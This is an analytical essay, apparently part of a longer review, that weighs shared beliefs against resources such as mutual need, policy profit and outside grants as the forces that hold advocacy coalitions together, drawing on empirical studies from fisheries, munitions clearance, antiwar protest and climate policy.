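Profit from the policy has no term of its own because it is part of *L*, the loss the member would suffer if the opponents won. A shop that expects to sell five hundred more bicycles if the lanes are built will sell them whether or not its owner attended the hearing. The owner therefore has the same temptation to stay at home as a parent who wants the lanes for their children's safety. A financial stake doesn't solve Schlager's problem unless it is so large that the shop would pay for the whole campaign itself.

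Only a coalition's participants receive the benefits of mutual need or outside payment. Olson called these rewards selective incentives. For example, if a researcher shares unpublished injury figures only with groups that help collect them, those groups have a reason to keep helping.

The three bonds should also break at different times. Mutual need ends when one partner no longer has what the other wants, or when the other can get it elsewhere. Profit from a policy can stop mattering once the policy is secure or when the market changes. Outside payment ends on the date set in a contract, unless the funder renews it. Most of the evidence for the resource view concerns mutual need or profit from the policy, and rather little concerns outside payment.

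### Members who need each other

The clearest result in favour of mutual need comes from marine aquaculture, the farming of fish and shellfish at sea. In *Explaining Coordination in Collaborative Partnerships*, Calanni, Siddiki and colleagues (2015) studied ten American partnerships whose members had different beliefs and interests. Using interviews and questionnaires from 2009 to 2011, they tested whether participants preferred to coordinate with people who shared their beliefs, people they trusted, or people who held critical resources.

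Specific aspects of trust and resources mattered more than shared beliefs. The finding is more persuasive because Weible, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier found in the Californian fishing conflict that beliefs predicted partners better than influence did.

It is less clear that trust belongs to the resource side of the argument. Sabatier expected shared beliefs to produce trust, so a defender of the framework could say that beliefs had their effect through trust. But Schlager argues that people learn whom to trust by dealing with them repeatedly and exchanging things such as information and contacts. If most of the trust in the aquaculture partnerships arose that way, it would support the resource view. Because we don't know how it arose, it is safer to treat trust as a third explanation.

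The setting also somewhat favoured the resource explanation, because everyone in these partnerships had already agreed to work with people who held different views. The study therefore shows how people choose partners within a mixed group, not why like-minded groups form an alliance against an opponent.

The finding also provides little evidence about funding. Calanni (2012), in *Financing of startup operations and research still needed*, reported that participants saw little or no effect of the partnerships on the financing of new businesses and research, but did see effects on leases, licences and permits. One would expect mutual need here, since a farmer can't start without a permit and an official can't sensibly issue one without knowing the farmer's plans.

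Matti and Sandström (2013), in *The Defining Elements of Advocacy Coalitions*, found the opposite in a study of Swedish policy on large carnivores, whose protection sets conservationists against many hunters and farmers. Actors' perception that another organisation shared their beliefs predicted coordination better than their perception of its influence did. Normative policy core beliefs, about what the policy ought to achieve, explained coordination particularly well, while deep core beliefs seemed not to affect how coalitions were structured.

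One weakness of this evidence is that perceived agreement may result from coordination. A hunters' club that has worked with a farmers' union for five years may well assume that the union thinks as it does, even on questions they have never discussed. The evidence still counts against the resource view, and Matti and Sandström read it as support for the framework.

The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Weible's Californian study and the Swedish one measured resource dependency by perceived influence, whereas Calanni and colleagues tested whether people sought out those with critical resources. An organisation can be influential without having anything a particular group needs. A farmers' union may have influence with the minister, for example, but that is little help to a wildlife charity that needs data on wolf numbers. Influence is therefore a rough proxy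 for dependence, and in these studies the resource view found more support when researchers tested resources more directly. The disputes also differed, so the measure can't be the whole explanation.

A second difficulty is that organisations often have contact with others who are not their allies. *Shared Positions on Divisive Beliefs Explain Interorganizational Collaboration* (Karimo, Wagner and colleagues, 2022) describes work by Lee and Dodge on an American network concerned with fracking, a method of extracting gas and oil from rock. Most organisations in the network kept up some communication with others they distrusted, to watch, persuade or discourage them. Public agencies and legal organisations sometimes went further and collaborated with actors they distrusted, to stay neutral.

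Resource dependency theory explains well why groups keep ties even with opponents, who may hold useful information. It explains coalitions less well because such ties don't require a shared goal. A shopkeepers' group and a cycling campaign may both phone the same transport official every week for ten years, but that wouldn't make them allies. A theory of coalitions also has to explain why members who need one another pursue a common goal, and that explanation usually comes from outside resource dependency theory.

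### Members who profit from the policy

After the Second World War, about 1.6 million tonnes of munitions ended up on the seabed in German waters. For decades, the authorities removed munitions only when they posed an immediate danger, although the munitions also threatened the environment. Pechmann and Hinkel used interviews and documents to trace how this policy changed between 2000 and 2021.

At first, one coalition dominated the subsystem and kept the policy unchanged, helped by material beliefs. Competing coalitions then emerged, and the subsystem became collaborative once the pursuit of money and influence aligned with environmental aims.

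This is good evidence that a shared interest in a policy can join groups with different motives, but weaker evidence that such alliances last. Pechmann and Hinkel attribute the eventual collaboration partly to existing coalitions breaking up and new actors arriving. Self-interest supported the old arrangement for a time and then helped to replace it, so the stability of the alliances depended on the opportunities behind them.

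Those opportunities have since grown. After successful test recoveries in the western Baltic, the German government is to provide 50 million euros a year for six years, according to the updated article *Government pledges millions for munitions recovery* (Steiner, 2024). A federal centre in Rostock will coordinate the work, and a disposal platform should start operating in 2028. Companies that win contracts will have a strong reason to defend the programme. It is less certain that they will have any reason to keep working with environmental groups, since they can now deal with the government directly.

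The idea of material beliefs also makes it hard to imagine evidence against the belief view. If wanting to make money counts as a belief, supporters of the framework can explain almost any alliance by saying that its members share one. Two clearance companies might both believe that clearance will be profitable and still compete for the same contract, because each wants the profit for itself. It seems better to keep Pechmann and Hinkel's observation that interests belong in the analysis, without treating a shared wish for profit as the kind of shared belief Sabatier had in mind.

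The German case also helps in judging how reliable partners with material interests are. If the framework's fifth hypothesis is right, a coalition should worry more about its companies than its charities, because a company can change position without upsetting its supporters. Pechmann and Hinkel object that each type of actor may be constrained on beliefs of its own type, which would make companies more reliable than the hypothesis implies.

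A clearance company, for example, could easily start talking about marine life but would find it awkward to say that clearance is a waste of money. That makes it a fairly dependable ally while its financial interest lasts. But its environmental language is weak evidence of its motives, so anyone who codes its public statements might wrongly conclude that it shares the environmental groups' policy core beliefs.

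Canadian climate policy offers a similar example. Daniel Nohrstedt, a Swedish political scientist, had suggested in 2010 that the framework should include interests among the motives for joining a coalition. David Blair examined this question in a 2019 paper for IPPA's *Advocacy Coalition Framework* panel, which followed the supporters of carbon pricing over twenty years. The original coalition believed that carbon pricing would be good for the environment. Important parts of the business community later joined the coalition, and the federal government then adopted a nationwide carbon pricing strategy.

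According to Blair, business kept its core beliefs but revised its view of its own interests, partly because circumstances had changed and partly because an influential group of economists had made the case for carbon pricing. A company has to work out which policy would benefit it, and other people can influence its answer. An ally that joins a coalition because an economist persuaded it may therefore leave if another economist changes its mind.

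Economic interests also don't fully explain policy. Schlager draws on Paul Quirk's account of how the United States deregulated several industries. In airlines and trucking, no major economic group inside or outside the industry actively supported deregulation. In telecommunications, officials and their allies in Congress achieved it despite organised opposition from the telephone companies. Quirk attributes deregulation to officials who had become convinced over more than a decade that competition was beneficial. His argument concerns policy change, not how long coalitions last, but it is a reason not to assume that the groups with the most money at stake drive events.

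### Members whom an outsider pays

Research on nonprofit organisations comes closest to the case of the parents' association, which a foundation pays to take part. Most of that research, however, concerns government funding.

Kim, Macindoe and Faulk (2025), in *How Revenue Sources Impact Nonprofit Advocacy*, sorted nineteen forms of policy engagement by whether nonprofits worked in partnership with government, supplemented what it does, or put pressure on it as an adversary. Nonprofits that received a larger share of their income from government did more of all three, contrary to the common suspicion that public money keeps charities quiet.

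Organisations can be active in advocacy without pursuing their own cause. *Keeping the Lights On* (Mosley 2012) examined organisations that provide services to homeless people. Government funding strongly motivated their managers to advocate, because they hoped to secure their relationship with the funder. As a result, they focused more on obtaining resources and promoting their own organisations than on changing policy or representing their clients.

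The two findings are compatible, since Kim and colleagues measured how much organisations advocated and Mosley examined the purpose of their advocacy. Mosley's finding matters more for coalitions. If members come to meetings mainly to stay on good terms with a funder, even high attendance is a poor sign of their commitment to one another.

*How does policy funding context matter to networks* compared two social service networks in the same American state and found that the type of funding affected which interest organisations took part and how the networks were structured. The adult basic education network had 47 actors and discretionary funding, while the mental health network had 40 actors and funding required by law. With only one network of each type, though, other differences between education and mental health could explain some of the results.

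In all three studies, government is both a source of money and a target of advocacy. A homeless shelter lobbies the people who finance it and has a direct interest in the next budget. The relationship is different when a private foundation pays groups to influence somebody else, because a group can then please its funder without winning the policy, or the reverse. The studies also don't follow coalitions over time, so they can't show whether paid members stay longer than committed ones.

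The theory itself gives some reason to doubt that shared funding holds a coalition together, because a grant makes each recipient depend on the funder but not on the other recipients. Groups with the same donor may have no ties to each other, and may even compete for the next round of grants. They become a coalition only if the funder makes joint work a condition of the money or the groups discover that they need each other.

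A funder that does require joint work can solve part of Schlager's problem. It covers the cost of coordinating, and its reporting requirements replace some of the monitoring that members would otherwise do. But Ostrom associated long-lasting cooperation with several conditions, including that monitors answer to the members and that the people most affected by the rules can help change them. A grant officer answers to the foundation's board, and the foundation normally writes the rules. Ostrom did not derive these conditions from political alliances, so they may not fully apply to coalitions. If they do, a funder that wants its coalition to last would have to give members some control over the monitoring and the rules.

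## When beliefs matter more and when resources do

Shared beliefs mattered more in the Californian fishing dispute, and trust and resources mattered more in the aquaculture partnerships. Both results could be right under the conditional view, in which the setting determines whether shared beliefs or resources do most to hold an alliance together.

This view can explain almost anything after the fact. If an alliance based on shared beliefs breaks up, its supporters can say that the conditions for a belief-based coalition were missing. The view therefore needs conditions that researchers can check before they know which alliances survived. Researchers have mostly proposed four: the level of conflict, the kind of belief members share, how closely members work together, and the age of the issue.

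### Conflict

Ingold and colleagues cite several studies, including Calanni's on aquaculture, to support the finding that belief homophily is more common in adversarial subsystems than in collaborative ones. They think this is because people who feel threatened by their opponents look for allies who agree with them. Where nobody feels threatened, organisations can choose partners for other reasons, such as useful contacts or good data.

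A threat can also make up for some lack of agreement. Whittier reports in *Rethinking Coalitions* that the sociologists Holly McCammon and Nella Van Dyke compared many case studies. They found that a coalition needed either compatible ideologies or a threat to its members' goals, and that most grew out of compatible ideologies. A threat could bring together groups that already had social ties, but not groups that were far apart ideologically. Van Dyke and Amos give an example from Cleveland, where class divisions separated the local chapters of the National Organization for Women, a large American feminist group. The chapters joined forces when opponents of abortion tried to close the city's clinics.

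An alliance brought together by a threat may not outlive it. The best-documented case is the American movement against the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Michael Heaney and Fabio Rojas surveyed 5,398 demonstrators between 2007 and 2009 and interviewed movement leaders. In *The Partisan Dynamics of Contention* (2011), they argue that many Democrats had joined the protests because they opposed the Republicans. These Democrats left as their party won elections, although the wars went on.

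The largest antiwar protest of the period drew over 100,000 people in January 2007, while protests in October 2009 drew hundreds, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by Econlib (2011). The share of protesters who called themselves Democrats fell from about half to about a fifth. Truthdig's *Democrats Abandon the Anti-War Movement* reports that in 2009 alone, the Democrats' share fell from 37 percent in January to 19 percent in November, while the share belonging to third parties rose from 16 to 34 percent.

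These numbers also mean that the Democrats' departure can't be the whole explanation. If half of 100,000 protesters were not Democrats, that is 50,000 people. If four-fifths of a later crowd of, say, 500 were not Democrats, that is 400. More than 99 percent of the non-Democrats had therefore stopped coming too. This exaggerates the loss, because it compares the largest march of the period with ordinary ones, but the gap is still too big to ignore.

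Heaney and Rojas give a partial answer. They argue that the movement could no longer reach a critical mass without the Democrats, and that smaller, more radical coalitions replaced its broad ones. In the earlier inequality, *L* (the loss a member expects if the opponents win) fell for the Democrats. For everyone else, *p* (the difference that taking part makes) may have fallen, because a march of 500 people achieves very little. So when some members leave an alliance, others can leave too, even if they are as committed as ever.

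A survey of demonstrators doesn't directly show which organisations stopped working together, but Good Authority, a political science blog, describes the same break between the antiwar movement and pro-Democratic groups such as MoveOn.

The timing makes the role of fear more convincing. In *Party in the Street* (2015), Heaney and Rojas argue that the Democrats' electoral success and hostility to President Bush did more to end the movement than changes in foreign policy did. In a passage that ZNetwork quotes, they add that after the Democrats' gains in the 2006 elections, movement leaders stopped sponsoring lobby days, just when antiwar voices were best placed to pressure Congress. If members had acted mainly on their chances of changing policy, they would probably have lobbied harder.

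A defender of the belief view could reply that these Democrats opposed Bush more than the wars, so they never shared the movement's policy core beliefs and the alliance was a coalition of convenience from the start. That may be true, but it would have been hard to tell in 2007, when both groups carried the same signs and would have told an interviewer that they opposed the wars. The interviewer would have had to ask whether they would still march if a Democratic president were in charge of the wars.

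Money for the movement also dried up over the same period. Van Dyke and Amos cite the sociologist Suzanne Staggenborg's suggestion that supporters donate more when a movement could win or is in danger of losing. If so, the end of a threat can weaken members' commitment and reduce funding at the same time. Someone who looked only at the alliance's finances might conclude that it ended because it ran out of money.

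A common threat does not guarantee unity either. *Coalition dissolution, mobilization, and network dynamics in the U.S. antiwar movement* (2008) examines an earlier split between two antiwar groups, United for Peace and Justice and ANSWER. They parted while Bush was still president and the Iraq War was continuing.

### The kind of belief

Tests have not given especially strong support to the framework's claim that allies need to agree on the policy core. Karimo and colleagues propose instead that organisations tend to collaborate with others that take the same side on the subsystem's most disputed current questions, whether these concern basic values or the details of a tax. They call this the "divisive beliefs" hypothesis. If everyone in the city already agrees that road deaths are a problem, that belief gives the cycling campaign no reason to prefer the parents' association to the motorists'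 club.

Karimo and colleagues tested the hypothesis with surveys on climate policy in eleven countries, including Germany, Brazil, Japan and Finland. The surveys took place between 2010 and 2016 and had 43 to 91 respondents per country. Each organisation named the others with which it had a "long-term and mutually collaborative relationship" and said how far it agreed with 30 to 67 statements. For each country, Karimo and colleagues then picked the ten statements on which answers varied most. They compared how well three kinds of agreement predicted collaboration: agreement on those ten statements, on general beliefs about climate policy, and on policy instruments.

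Agreement on divisive beliefs and agreement on general beliefs each predicted collaboration in ten of the eleven countries, and agreement on instruments did so in eight. Divisive beliefs had the largest effect in five countries, general beliefs in two and instruments in two, with ties in the remaining two. Support for the hypothesis was strongest in Japan, where the odds of collaboration were about 15 times higher for the pair of organisations that agreed most on divisive beliefs than for the pair that agreed least. For general beliefs, the odds were about 6 times higher.

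This support is moderate because, in most countries, the three estimates differ little compared with their margins of error. Divisive statements also have a built-in statistical advantage, since a statement that everybody answers the same way can't help predict who works with whom. Still, the measure lets researchers identify divisive beliefs before they know who collaborates, which the conditional view badly needs.

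The statements that divided organisations varied greatly by country, and 52 statements made at least one country's list. The statement that human activity is an important driver of climate change was among the least disputed everywhere. Nuclear power divided organisations in nine countries but not in Portugal, which has no reactors, or in Germany, where the government had decided the year before the survey to phase it out. A government decision can therefore end a dispute that had given some organisations a reason to work together. The framework expects beliefs to hold a coalition together because they change slowly, but the questions in dispute can change within a year.

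One result from the same data supports the resource view. In all eleven countries, organisations were more likely to collaborate with those they themselves considered influential, while a general reputation for influence mattered in only five. Beliefs and resources thus both seem to have mattered in the same subsystems, which doesn't quite fit the idea that each matters in its own kind of setting. The conditional view is more plausible as a claim about how much each one matters in a given setting.

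An alliance may break up without any member changing its mind, because the issues in dispute can change. Van Dyke and Amos describe research by Kretschmer on Feminists for Life, an American group that supported women's rights and opposed abortion. The group had worked with feminist organisations such as NOW for the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed constitutional guarantee of equality between the sexes, and against sexual and domestic violence. Feminist organisations seldom discussed abortion in the early 1970s. After *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 Supreme Court decision that established a constitutional right to abortion, abortion became one of their most prominent issues. Feminists for Life then had increasing difficulty finding partners.

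A researcher measuring divisive beliefs among these groups in 1972 might well have missed the disagreement that later separated them. The street coalition could have a similar problem. If the city proposed compulsory bicycle helmets, the parents' association would probably support the rule, and the cycling campaign might oppose it for fear that fewer people would ride. Neither group has reason to raise the subject before then. Knowing what a coalition's members have not discussed, as well as what they agree on, therefore helps in judging how long it will last.

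A grant would probably have done little to repair Feminists for Life's ties with its former partners, who had come to see opposition to abortion as incompatible with feminism. It could have paid for the group's own work or for joint meetings. But to win the former partners back, a funder would have had to pay them enough to make up for the anger of their own supporters.

### How closely members work together

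How much disagreement an alliance can tolerate depends partly on how much its members do together. Van Dyke and Amos conclude from their review that loose or occasional alliances can manage with little common ideology, whereas members who attend the same meetings and plan joint events need more. They reached this view while trying to explain a result that contradicted most of the research they reviewed.

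In *Frame Brokerage in the Pure Food Movement, 1879–1906*, Haydu (2012) describes the campaign against adulterated food in the United States as the work of a diverse coalition. The Farmers' Alliance blamed big business in the East. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which campaigned against alcohol, argued that impure food gave people diseased appetites and led them to drink. The National Consumers' League thought women should take up the issue because they were responsible for protecting the household. Haydu argues that these differences broadened the coalition and helped it win the 1906 Food and Drug Act. Women's groups acted as brokers by translating the issue for different audiences.

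In the framework's terms, these groups shared only part of a policy core. They agreed that adulterated food was a serious problem and that the government should act, but they had quite different ideas about what was wrong and why it mattered. The case helps correct the belief view, but it is weaker evidence of how long such alliances last, because particular groups may have cooperated for only part of the campaign's roughly 25 years. Still, it suggests that an alliance with a single goal can last for years if the goal takes years to reach. The expectation that coalitions of convenience will be short-lived may depend on their goals usually being quick to settle.

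Members of closer alliances have more to argue about. Van Dyke and Amos cite a formal antiwar coalition in the Netherlands whose members quarrelled over strategy and how to present their case, which made it harder to mobilise people. They also cite researchers who think coalitions working for change in a local community need more agreement than most, because their members deal with each other so often.

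Beliefs about how to do politics, as well as beliefs about policy, can affect whether groups form coalitions. Van Dyke and Amos report Roth's finding that many American women's organisations in the early 1970s failed to form coalitions across racial lines even though their goals were broadly similar. They widely believed that people should campaign only on matters that affected them directly, not on behalf of others. Lichterman studied an environmental group that stayed out of a coalition because its members saw activism as an individual project rather than a community one. The framework's three tiers have no obvious place for beliefs of this kind, so a survey of policy beliefs could miss a serious obstacle to working together.

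Schlager's argument about collective action implies that close alliances also cost more to run, so they seem to need both more agreement and more money than loose ones, and a shortage of either could end them. Suppose the health foundation pays the street coalition's members to meet every week instead of twice a year. The grant covers the extra cost, but the members now have to agree on the wording of every leaflet, and differences that never mattered before may start to divide them. Nobody seems to have directly tested whether funding can divide a coalition in this way, though the idea follows fairly naturally from Van Dyke and Amos's conclusion.

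Even a coalition with strong common values may need procedures to keep its leaders and supporters in agreement. Van Dyke and Amos mention an inter-faith coalition that endured partly because of values such as empathy and accountability. Its grassroots supporters regularly questioned its representatives about their intentions. This practice resembles Ostrom's condition that monitors should answer to the members.

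Whittier's own research concerns a relationship looser than a coalition, between American feminists and religious conservatives who both campaigned against pornography in the 1980s. The conservatives saw pornography as a threat to the family and sexual morality, and each side opposed the other's wider movement. Whittier examined congressional hearings, court briefs and archives and found that the two sides met only occasionally, kept most of their cooperation partial or covert, and never developed a common strategy or way of presenting the issue. She therefore disagrees with the many accounts that treat them as the classic example of a coalition between ideological opponents.

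Whittier calls such groups "collaborative adversarial movements" and regards their relationships as inherently unstable. Activists who work with opponents face criticism from their own side, so cooperation is harder for them than for people who agree. The relationship may last if the issue stays unresolved for a long time. In the pornography case, the two sides became opponents again. Loose contact lets people with very different beliefs help each other but gives them little reason to continue.

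### The age of the issue

All of this assumes that people know what they think about an issue. In a nascent subsystem, many are undecided, and nobody knows which level of government will handle the issue. This matters for the comparison because funded alliances may form around quite new issues, possibly including AI risk.

Ingold and colleagues studied three such issues in Switzerland. They surveyed organisations about fracking in the canton of Neuchâtel in 2014, and about food waste and antimicrobial resistance (the growing ability of microbes to survive medicines) at the national level in 2022. The analysis covers 22 actors on fracking, 47 on food waste and 37 on antimicrobial resistance, including public agencies, parties, companies, charities and universities. For each issue, a statistical procedure sorted the actors into two clusters by their policy core beliefs, and separately into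 two clusters by their views on secondary aspects. A cluster is a group of actors who gave similar answers, and its members need not work together.

To see whether they did, Ingold and colleagues calculated densities, which are the number of actual ties divided by the number of possible ties. In a group of ten organisations, each can name nine others as partners, so 90 ties are possible. If the organisations name 18 partners in total, the density is 0.20.

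For food waste, the larger cluster on policy core beliefs had 32 members, who gave weight to social equity and a secure food supply as well as to the environment and the economy. The smaller cluster had 15 members, mainly economic and liberal organisations, who prioritised only the environment and the economy. Each row in the table shows how often the members of one cluster named partners in their own cluster and in the other.

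| Who named partners | Partners in the larger cluster | Partners in the smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Larger cluster (32 actors) | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Smaller cluster (15 actors) | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Members of both clusters named partners in the larger cluster more often than partners in the smaller one, perhaps because organisations in the larger cluster were more prominent or more useful to work with. If actors preferred partners who shared their beliefs, members of the smaller cluster would have mostly named each other.

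Two actors with similar core beliefs were only about a fifth more likely to have a tie than two actors from different clusters. This estimate comes from converting the four densities back into numbers of ties. The larger cluster has 32 × 31 = 992 possible internal ties, and its density of 0.29 means that about 288 of them existed. The smaller cluster has 15 × 14 = 210 possible internal ties, of which about 36 existed. Together, 27 percent of the possible ties within clusters existed. Between the clusters, about 216 of the 2 × 32 × 15 = 960 possible ties existed, or 22.5 percent.

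These figures support Ingold and colleagues' conclusion that beliefs explain only part of the coordination on new issues. Their conclusion that secondary aspects shape coordination more strongly than core beliefs do is harder to accept. For food waste, grouping actors by secondary aspects gives tie densities of 26 percent within clusters and 22.5 percent between them, almost the same as grouping them by core beliefs. For antimicrobial resistance, actors with similar core beliefs were more likely to have ties than others (19 percent compared with 12.5 percent), but actors with similar views on secondary aspects were not (16 percent compared with 19 percent). The highest densities for secondary aspects come from tiny clusters, such as the four actors who opposed a ban on fracking, whose density of 0.58 amounts to about 7 of 12 possible ties.

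It is also unclear whether the newness of these issues explains the weak effect of beliefs. On food waste and antimicrobial resistance, the two clusters had very similar core beliefs and disagreed mainly about instruments, such as market-based measures. Under the divisive beliefs hypothesis, agreement on the core should matter little in such cases, however old the issue is. Actors disagreed more sharply about fracking, and Ingold and colleagues say that coordination there looked more like coordination in mature subsystems. The chapter includes no mature subsystem for comparison, so the effects of conflict and age are hard to separate. The fracking result is also not strictly comparable with the other two, because that survey asked about exchanging information and the others asked about collaboration.

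The future of an early alliance may depend on whether its issue gets a subsystem of its own. If an existing subsystem absorbs the issue, Ingold and colleagues expect the old coalitions to carry over. A dispute about electric scooters, for instance, might continue the dispute about bicycle lanes, with the same people on each side. If a new subsystem forms, they expect fragmented beliefs and coalitions of convenience.

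Garic and Leifeld (2025), in *A Three-Stage Model of the Maturation of Nascent Policy Subsystems*, try to explain how stable coalitions emerge from this confusion. They divide the actors into two types. "Solution-oriented" actors, such as health agencies and political parties, have to consider a broad public, while "vested interests", such as airlines and trade unions, speak for a particular group. Their model has three stages:

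1. **Problem discovery.** Most solution-oriented actors search for answers together and support many of the same proposals, even across party lines. Vested interests already know what they want to protect and form small groups of their own.
2. **Differentiation.** Once enough proposals are available, actors compare them with their own values and begin to disagree. The large group splits up, and vested interests make more specific demands.
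3. **Consolidation.** Actors find that they can't afford to campaign alone and fear that their opponents will unite first. They join others with compatible beliefs until two large coalitions face each other.

Garic and Leifeld developed the model from the British debate about COVID-19, using 415 articles from the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and the *Telegraph*. They coded 523 statements by 113 organisations from two weeks in March 2020, and 1,631 statements by 248 actors from about three weeks in October and November. They linked two actors who agreed on more proposals than they disagreed on, then looked for clusters in the network.

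In March, the government, its scientific advisory group SAGE, the National Health Service and several universities belonged to one large cluster. Charities, business groups and unions formed others, with airlines and sports organisations at the edge. By autumn, SAGE was in a separate cluster with the opposition Labour Party and others who thought the government's measures too weak. Religious organisations and Conservative members of parliament who were worried about civil liberties formed another new cluster.

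If the model is right, early agreement is a poor guide to which alliances will last. The government and its scientists supported the same proposals in March but were in different clusters within eight months. The model also implies that material interests organise people sooner than beliefs do on a new issue, because an airline knows at once what a travel ban will cost it. The resource view should therefore explain coalitions better than the belief view in the early years, though it could later lose that advantage.

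The evidence for the third stage is weak. Garic and Leifeld infer consolidation from the divisions visible by November 2020, when their data end, but no large coalitions had formed by then. They developed the model from the same data they use to illustrate it, and chose how finely to divide the network partly by what made theoretical sense. They say the model needs testing on other cases. The pandemic was also an unusual issue because it affected everyone and forced governments to act within days, whereas earlier research suggests that a subsystem can take up to a decade to mature. And because the data come from newspaper reports of what organisations said, they can't show who was working with whom.

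Their explanation for consolidation, that campaigning alone takes too much of a small group's time and money, suggests that a generous grant might delay a merger by allowing each group to keep its own office and proposals. A funder that wanted a lasting coalition on a new issue could then end up with several small, well-funded groups that have never had to settle their differences.

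## Whether grants and joint work can create shared beliefs

Some groups might settle their differences if a funder made them work together. Suppose the health foundation requires every group it pays to attend the street coalition's meetings, so the parents' association, which cares mainly about school meals, spends three years meeting with cyclists. If the parents become convinced that the street needs bike lanes, they will stay without the money, and the coalition will have started to depend on shared beliefs rather than grants. Otherwise, they will leave after the last payment.

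On the belief view, this kind of conversion is possible but should be uncommon, because people rarely give up their policy core beliefs. Conversion should be easiest for groups like the parents' association, which had no settled view of streets. On the resource view, the association can stay in the coalition for what it needs from the other members, whatever it thinks about lanes.

The association came to its first meeting because of the grant, *g* in the earlier inequality. It will stay without *g* only if *p* × *L* + *m* is greater than *c*. Joint work could raise *L*, the loss the association would feel if the opponents won, which would suggest a change of mind. But it could also raise *m*, the value of what the association gets from its partners, so a coalition can outlast its grant without changing anyone's beliefs. For example, the parents may have come to rely on the cyclists' volunteers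 for the school fair.

### Four effects of a grant

Groups with the same funder often sound alike. A grant can contribute to this in four ways:

- Selection: the foundation picks groups that wanted bicycle lanes before they applied.
- Contact: the grant pays for meetings, and some of the people who attend change their minds.
- Changed statements: a group praises the lanes in its annual report because the foundation will read it, but its own opinion stays the same.
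- Changed aims: a group that has long wanted both safer streets and cheaper school buses works on streets, because nobody will pay for buses.

Only contact creates new shared beliefs. Selection can still produce a durable coalition, because its members already believed in the lanes before the grant. Changed statements should disappear when the money ends. Changed aims are harder to predict, because the group sincerely holds the belief it is acting on but might have acted on a different one if it had been free to choose.

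### Does working together change minds?

Henry, Dietz and Sweeney (2021), in *Coevolution of Networks and Beliefs in U.S. Environmental Risk Policy*, compared the beliefs and contacts of people involved in American policy on environmental risks in 1985 and 2000 (N=223). They found strong evidence of belief homophily, in which people form ties with others who share their beliefs, but relatively weak evidence of what they call policy-oriented learning, in which people already in contact become more alike.

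This is discouraging for a funder that hopes to create agreement by paying for meetings. However, the study's two measurements were fifteen years apart. If two people started working together in 1987, came to agree by 1990 and lost touch in 1995, neither measurement would show their contact. The study may therefore have missed some learning, though it would also have missed partnerships that began because people agreed.

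Kammerer and Ingold's three surveys of Swiss climate policy are closer together. They concluded that beliefs and coordination reinforce each other, but their evidence that coordination leads to shared beliefs is weaker than their evidence for the reverse. When they tested whether two organisations that worked together became more likely to hold similar beliefs, the estimate was slightly negative and very imprecise (−0.47, standard error 0.66), so the effect could be zero or substantial in either direction. They left this effect out of their final model, partly because including it made the model unstable.

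Their conclusion depends on an indirect effect. If the parents' association works with the cycling campaign, and the campaign agrees with the public health researcher, the parents become more likely to agree with the researcher too. In the final model, each such link made agreement about 26 percent more likely (estimate 0.235, standard error 0.067). The estimate was almost the same for policy core beliefs as for secondary aspects, which is surprising if core beliefs are much harder to change.

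It would be odd if organisations came to agree with their partners' friends but not with their partners. The result may arise because the two measures overlap. A group that moves towards its partner's position will usually also move towards everyone who shares that position, and the model's estimate of the indirect effect may then include both movements. Joint work seems to draw organisations towards a like-minded cluster, but the Swiss data probably can't show one partner persuading another.

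The data also can't show whether organisations changed their beliefs or only their statements. Kammerer and Ingold acknowledge that organisations may word their consultation submissions strategically because they know senior officials will read them. Allies who share the drafting of a submission will also sound more alike, even if they haven't changed each other's beliefs.

Kammerer and Ingold mention another reason to doubt that contact has a strong effect. If working together reliably produced agreement, opponents who cooperate for years should eventually merge into a single coalition. Kammerer and Ingold say researchers have found little evidence of such mergers. Switzerland would be a natural place to look for them.

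### Whose beliefs people adopt

Contact may change minds mainly among people who already agree on something. Leifeld and Brandenberger (2024), in *Endogenous Coalition Formation in Policy Debates*, studied how organisations and politicians adopt positions from one another, using dated public statements from nine years of a policy debate. Each statement records who spoke, which proposal they discussed and whether they supported it. They found evidence for three processes:

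1. In **bonding**, an actor adopts a position from someone with whom it has already agreed on many other proposals.
2. In **bridging**, it adopts a position that many others hold, provided that it has agreed with each of them on at least one other proposal.
3. In **repulsion**, it takes the opposite position to actors it has disagreed with before.

Bridging is the most relevant to a broad funded coalition, and its measure is fairly simple. Suppose ten organisations comment on a proposal for car-free Sundays on the same day. Six support it, and four of those six have previously agreed with the parents' association about something else. The bridging score for supporting the proposal is 4/10, or 0.4. If only one of the four opponents has previously agreed with the association, the score for opposing it is 0.1. The association is therefore more likely to support the proposal.

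Older statements count for less. Leifeld and Brandenberger halve a statement's weight every 20 days, so that after *d* days it has

2^(−*d*/20)

of its original weight. After 60 days, this is one eighth. After a year, it is about one three-hundred-thousandth, which is effectively nothing. They report that the results don't depend much on the exact rate. But a model with such a short memory is better at explaining why an organisation repeats a popular position this month than why it still holds the position ten years later.

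The findings also concern what people said in public. Leifeld and Brandenberger think that actors partly copy their allies to avoid being attacked for inconsistent views, which an organisation could do without being convinced. Actors in the model also don't have to meet, since reading the newspaper is enough.

Still, the three processes suggest that if a funder holds joint meetings for groups that already agree on several questions, new positions will probably spread among them, as happened in a network of Wisconsin groups whose members took up each other's issues. If the meetings bring together the cycling campaign and the motorists' club, repulsion could leave them further apart. Contact would then change the most minds where the funder has chosen people who already agree, which makes the effects of selection and contact very difficult to separate.

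### Saying what a supporter wants to hear

Organisations can change how they present themselves much faster than what they believe. *The Marketing of Rebellion* (2005), by the political scientist Clifford Bob, compares movements that won support abroad with similar ones that did not. One of its cases is the Ogoni, a small people in the Niger Delta, where Shell and other companies extract oil. Ogoni leaders wanted political autonomy and a larger share of the oil revenue, but foreign organisations showed little interest. The leaders then put the environmental damage from oil ahead of autonomy in their international appeals, and found allies among environmental groups.

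This may have been more than a change of language, since oil had polluted Ogoni land and people there had complained about it for years. The leaders chose which of several sincere grievances to mention first. Even so, a foreign ally who read only the international appeals could have concluded that the Ogoni movement shared the ally's policy core, when the movement's main demand was different. The case also concerns allies in general rather than grants, though an organisation that needs money has at least as much reason to adapt its appeal.

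Justin Farrell looked for a similar effect of money in *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change* (2016). He collected 40,785 texts produced between 1993 and 2013 by 164 American organisations sceptical of climate policy, and used a computer model to sort them by theme. He then compared organisations that had corporate funding with those that had none, using ties to ExxonMobil and the Koch family foundations to identify funding. Funded organisations were more likely to produce polarising texts, and their themes developed differently over time.

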